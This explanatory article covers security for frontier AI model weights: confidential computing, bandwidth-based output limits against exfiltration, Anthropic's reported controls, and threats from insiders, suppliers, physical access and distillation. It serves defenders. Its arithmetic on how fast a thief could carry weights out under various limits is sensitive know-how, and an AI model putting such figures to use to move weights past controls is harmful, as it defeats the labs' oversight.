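RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, was the next strategic step for protecting them. The report sets three conditions for doing it properly. The hardware must withstand physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave the protected area, and only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers may run there.

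GPUs didn't fully meet these conditions when the SL5 draft came out in March 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attacker who broke that protection could also threaten the GPU. Manufacturers also excluded physical attacks from the protection they promised for commercial products. The draft calls for the AI chip to control its own memory and block the rest of the machine from accessing it, and cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't need to trust the main processor. New chips take years to develop, so labs have to ask manufacturers for such features early.

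If confidential computing works, an attacker can take over the Linux kernel, the scheduler and the virtual machine monitor without seeing the weights. Keeping the weights secret then doesn't depend on millions of lines of code that a lab can't realistically rewrite. The inference software and Nvidia's closed-source GPU libraries stay inside the protected area with the weights, so the hardware would not stop an attack like the one on NEAR AI. Using memory-safe code to read requests would leave fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit inside that area.

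For public services at SL5, RAND proposes a sealed device that stores the weights permanently and can only answer questions or fine-tune the model. Companies already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to guard encryption keys. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models. Designers would have to decide, among other things, how several devices could share one model and how to copy the weights to new devices when demand grows.

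### How long would it take to carry the weights out?

A thief could move a one-terabyte model over an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second network link in about 13 minutes. A limit on outgoing data can stretch this to years, whichever flaw the thief used to get in. If a slow cable sets that limit, using AI to find vulnerabilities faster doesn't increase the amount of data the cable can carry.

In RAND's example, researchers can upload unlimited code and data to a server that holds the weights, but the server sends back at most 400 KB an hour. This needn't slow researchers who read their results on a screen, because RAND puts human reading speed at no more than about 100 bits per second and the limit allows nearly nine times that.

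Running nonstop, the server would release about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 per cent of a 1 TB model. That is well within RAND's suggested limit of 1 per cent a year.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, so if the original uses 16 bits, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 GB. Many models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which are active at a time, and RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is about 63 GB. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. If the useful size is a tenth, or 100 GB, the server would release 3.5 per cent of it each year, and a thief would need more than 28 years to get all of it.

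RAND's other example is much looser. It gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, the accounts could move 600 GB a year, 60 times what the 1 per cent limit allows for a 1 TB model.

| Arrangement | Most that can leave in a year | Share of a 1 TB model | Share of a useful 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
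| One researcher with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| SL4 hardware limit of 5% a year | 50 GB | 5% | 50% |
| Fifty researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | All of it in two months |
| SL5 isolated network at 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | All of it in two months |

The quotas would slow a single dishonest researcher, who would need more than eight years to take 100 GB. They would do little against an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts. To stop 50 accounts from taking more than 1 per cent of a 1 TB model, a lab would have to cut each quota to about 17 MB a month, or 1.7 MB if it counted only the useful size.

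The SL5 figure in the table is stricter than it looks, because several people must approve each transfer out of the isolated network and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. The protection depends mainly on those people, so an attacker who deceived them could take a lot of the weights.

At SL4, the limit covers every network connection out of where the weights are stored, including the one that serves customers. RAND suggests enforcing it with cables of limited bandwidth, which an intruder can't reconfigure through software. Engineers also have to block other ways of moving data out, for example by removing Wi-Fi hardware and filling USB ports with epoxy.

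A limit of 5 per cent of 1 TB a year would allow about 1.6 KB a second, or about 400 tokens a second at four bytes of text per token. That is enough for roughly ten conversations at a time. If the lab based the limit on the useful 100 GB, one conversation would use it up. A lab could serve more customers from many separate sites, each with its own copy and its own limit, but an intruder who got into ten sites could take a different tenth of the model from each.

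This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. The first view fits a research server, where people mostly need short results, and the second fits a public chatbot, which has to send huge amounts of text.

The SL5 draft's physical limit avoids part of the conflict because the draft is mainly meant for a lab that uses its best models for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside could carry out. They do not specify the exact limit. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Training one model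 across several sites might then be impossible, or might require someone to carry each day's updates between sites.

All these limits depend on the model being much larger than the data people need from it. For a 20 GB model, a limit of 5 per cent a year would allow about eight tokens a second, too few for even one brisk conversation. The looser limit of 400 KB an hour would let an attacker take the useful tenth of the model in seven months. RAND accepts that its approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, and Thiergart and colleagues say that such models would need other controls.

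### Which of these controls do labs say they use?

Anthropic has published a lot about its plans and some details of its existing controls. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger security for weights that Anthropic introduced alongside the model Claude Opus 4. ("AI Safety Level 3" is Anthropic's term and doesn't mean RAND's SL3.) According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), the new measures included limits on outbound traffic to stop anyone from stealing a complete set of weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists sandboxes for training, testing and internal use among the measures meant to block harmful actions by its models.

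In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype isolated environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun putting other controls from the project into production. The prototypes didn't focus on physical security to match the isolation.

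Confidential computing has had less visible progress. In February, Anthropic was considering a study of whether it could use the technique throughout model research and development, according to its *Previous goals*. The study wasn't one of the two long-term security projects it chose in April. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it may still use confidential computing in places without disclosing it.

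The other project it chose checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic now signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. These signatures can reveal tampering with a model or its answers, but they don't prevent anyone from copying the weights.

Anthropic also added goals for the security of its computing platform and the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical machines. A lab that leaves a cloud provider gains control over more of the hardware and firmware, but must also guard and patch them. Anthropic aims to complete most of its listed security improvements by July 2027. It describes its present protections as strong against most thieves, but does not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future ones.

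Apple and NEAR AI have described their confidential computing systems in detail, but neither company is mainly trying to protect the weights of a frontier model. Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues say this doesn't necessarily mean that the contributors endorse all of it, let alone that their employers already follow it.

### Routes that no software rewrite closes

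About a tenth of recent break-ins began with a stolen login, which lets an attacker in without a software flaw. At SL2, RAND requires sensitive access to use physical security keys, which are much harder to steal remotely than passwords. If an attacker gets in anyway, the narrow interface and the output limit still apply, because they restrict authorised users too.

These protections also restrict insiders. An employee with permission to copy the weights is harder to stop, so RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy at SL3. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. In a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

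A supplier can deliver a compromised chip, program or update that passes every signature check because the supplier signed it. At SL3 and above, RAND wants any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself. A lab with hundreds of software suppliers would find this very hard to verify. Using fewer packages leaves fewer suppliers to check.

An attacker with physical access to the machines may be able to bypass the network and its output limit. RAND's examples of physical attacks include a raid on a Chicago data centre by masked thieves. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a running server holds them in usable form, and vendors of confidential computing for GPUs haven't promised to protect them from physical attack. The remaining defences are guards, locks, cameras and tamper-resistant hardware.

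In distillation, a competitor asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The resulting imitation may be good enough to be worth the trouble. Distillation works even when every program in the lab runs as intended, and any output limit loose enough to serve the public lets the answers through. RAND recommends watching for unusual numbers and patterns of questions from each user and across all users, since a competitor can spread the work over many accounts. The lab can then block the questions or suspend the accounts.

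### Secrets small enough to say aloud

Output limits don't protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It estimates that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

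Some of these insights fit into a few sentences. Under a limit of 400 KB an hour, an attacker could send out a page of text, which is about 3 KB, in less than half a minute. A training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, would take five hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that insights lack a natural "size defense", and that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

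They identify 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights, compared with 38 for weights. The 20 experts they consulted judged that even amateurs could easily exploit human weaknesses, for example by getting employees to talk too freely. Insights can also exist in many places at once. The same training method may be in source code, a slide presentation and several researchers' heads, so protecting the code leaves the other two exposed.

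The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or systems have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, with stricter separation at each level from the second up. The top two could require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would disrupt daily work more than protecting the weights does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another.

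Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a rival who has those can use it in every later model. A thief can also learn some of a lab's methods from its weights, so protecting insights requires protecting the weights too. A lab can still aim for different security levels, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

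Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each lab to decide which insights deserve protection. Some lose their value within weeks because someone else discovers them independently or finds something better, while others may give a lab an advantage for years. A lab could reserve the strictest rules for the few that will last and let its researchers discuss the rest.
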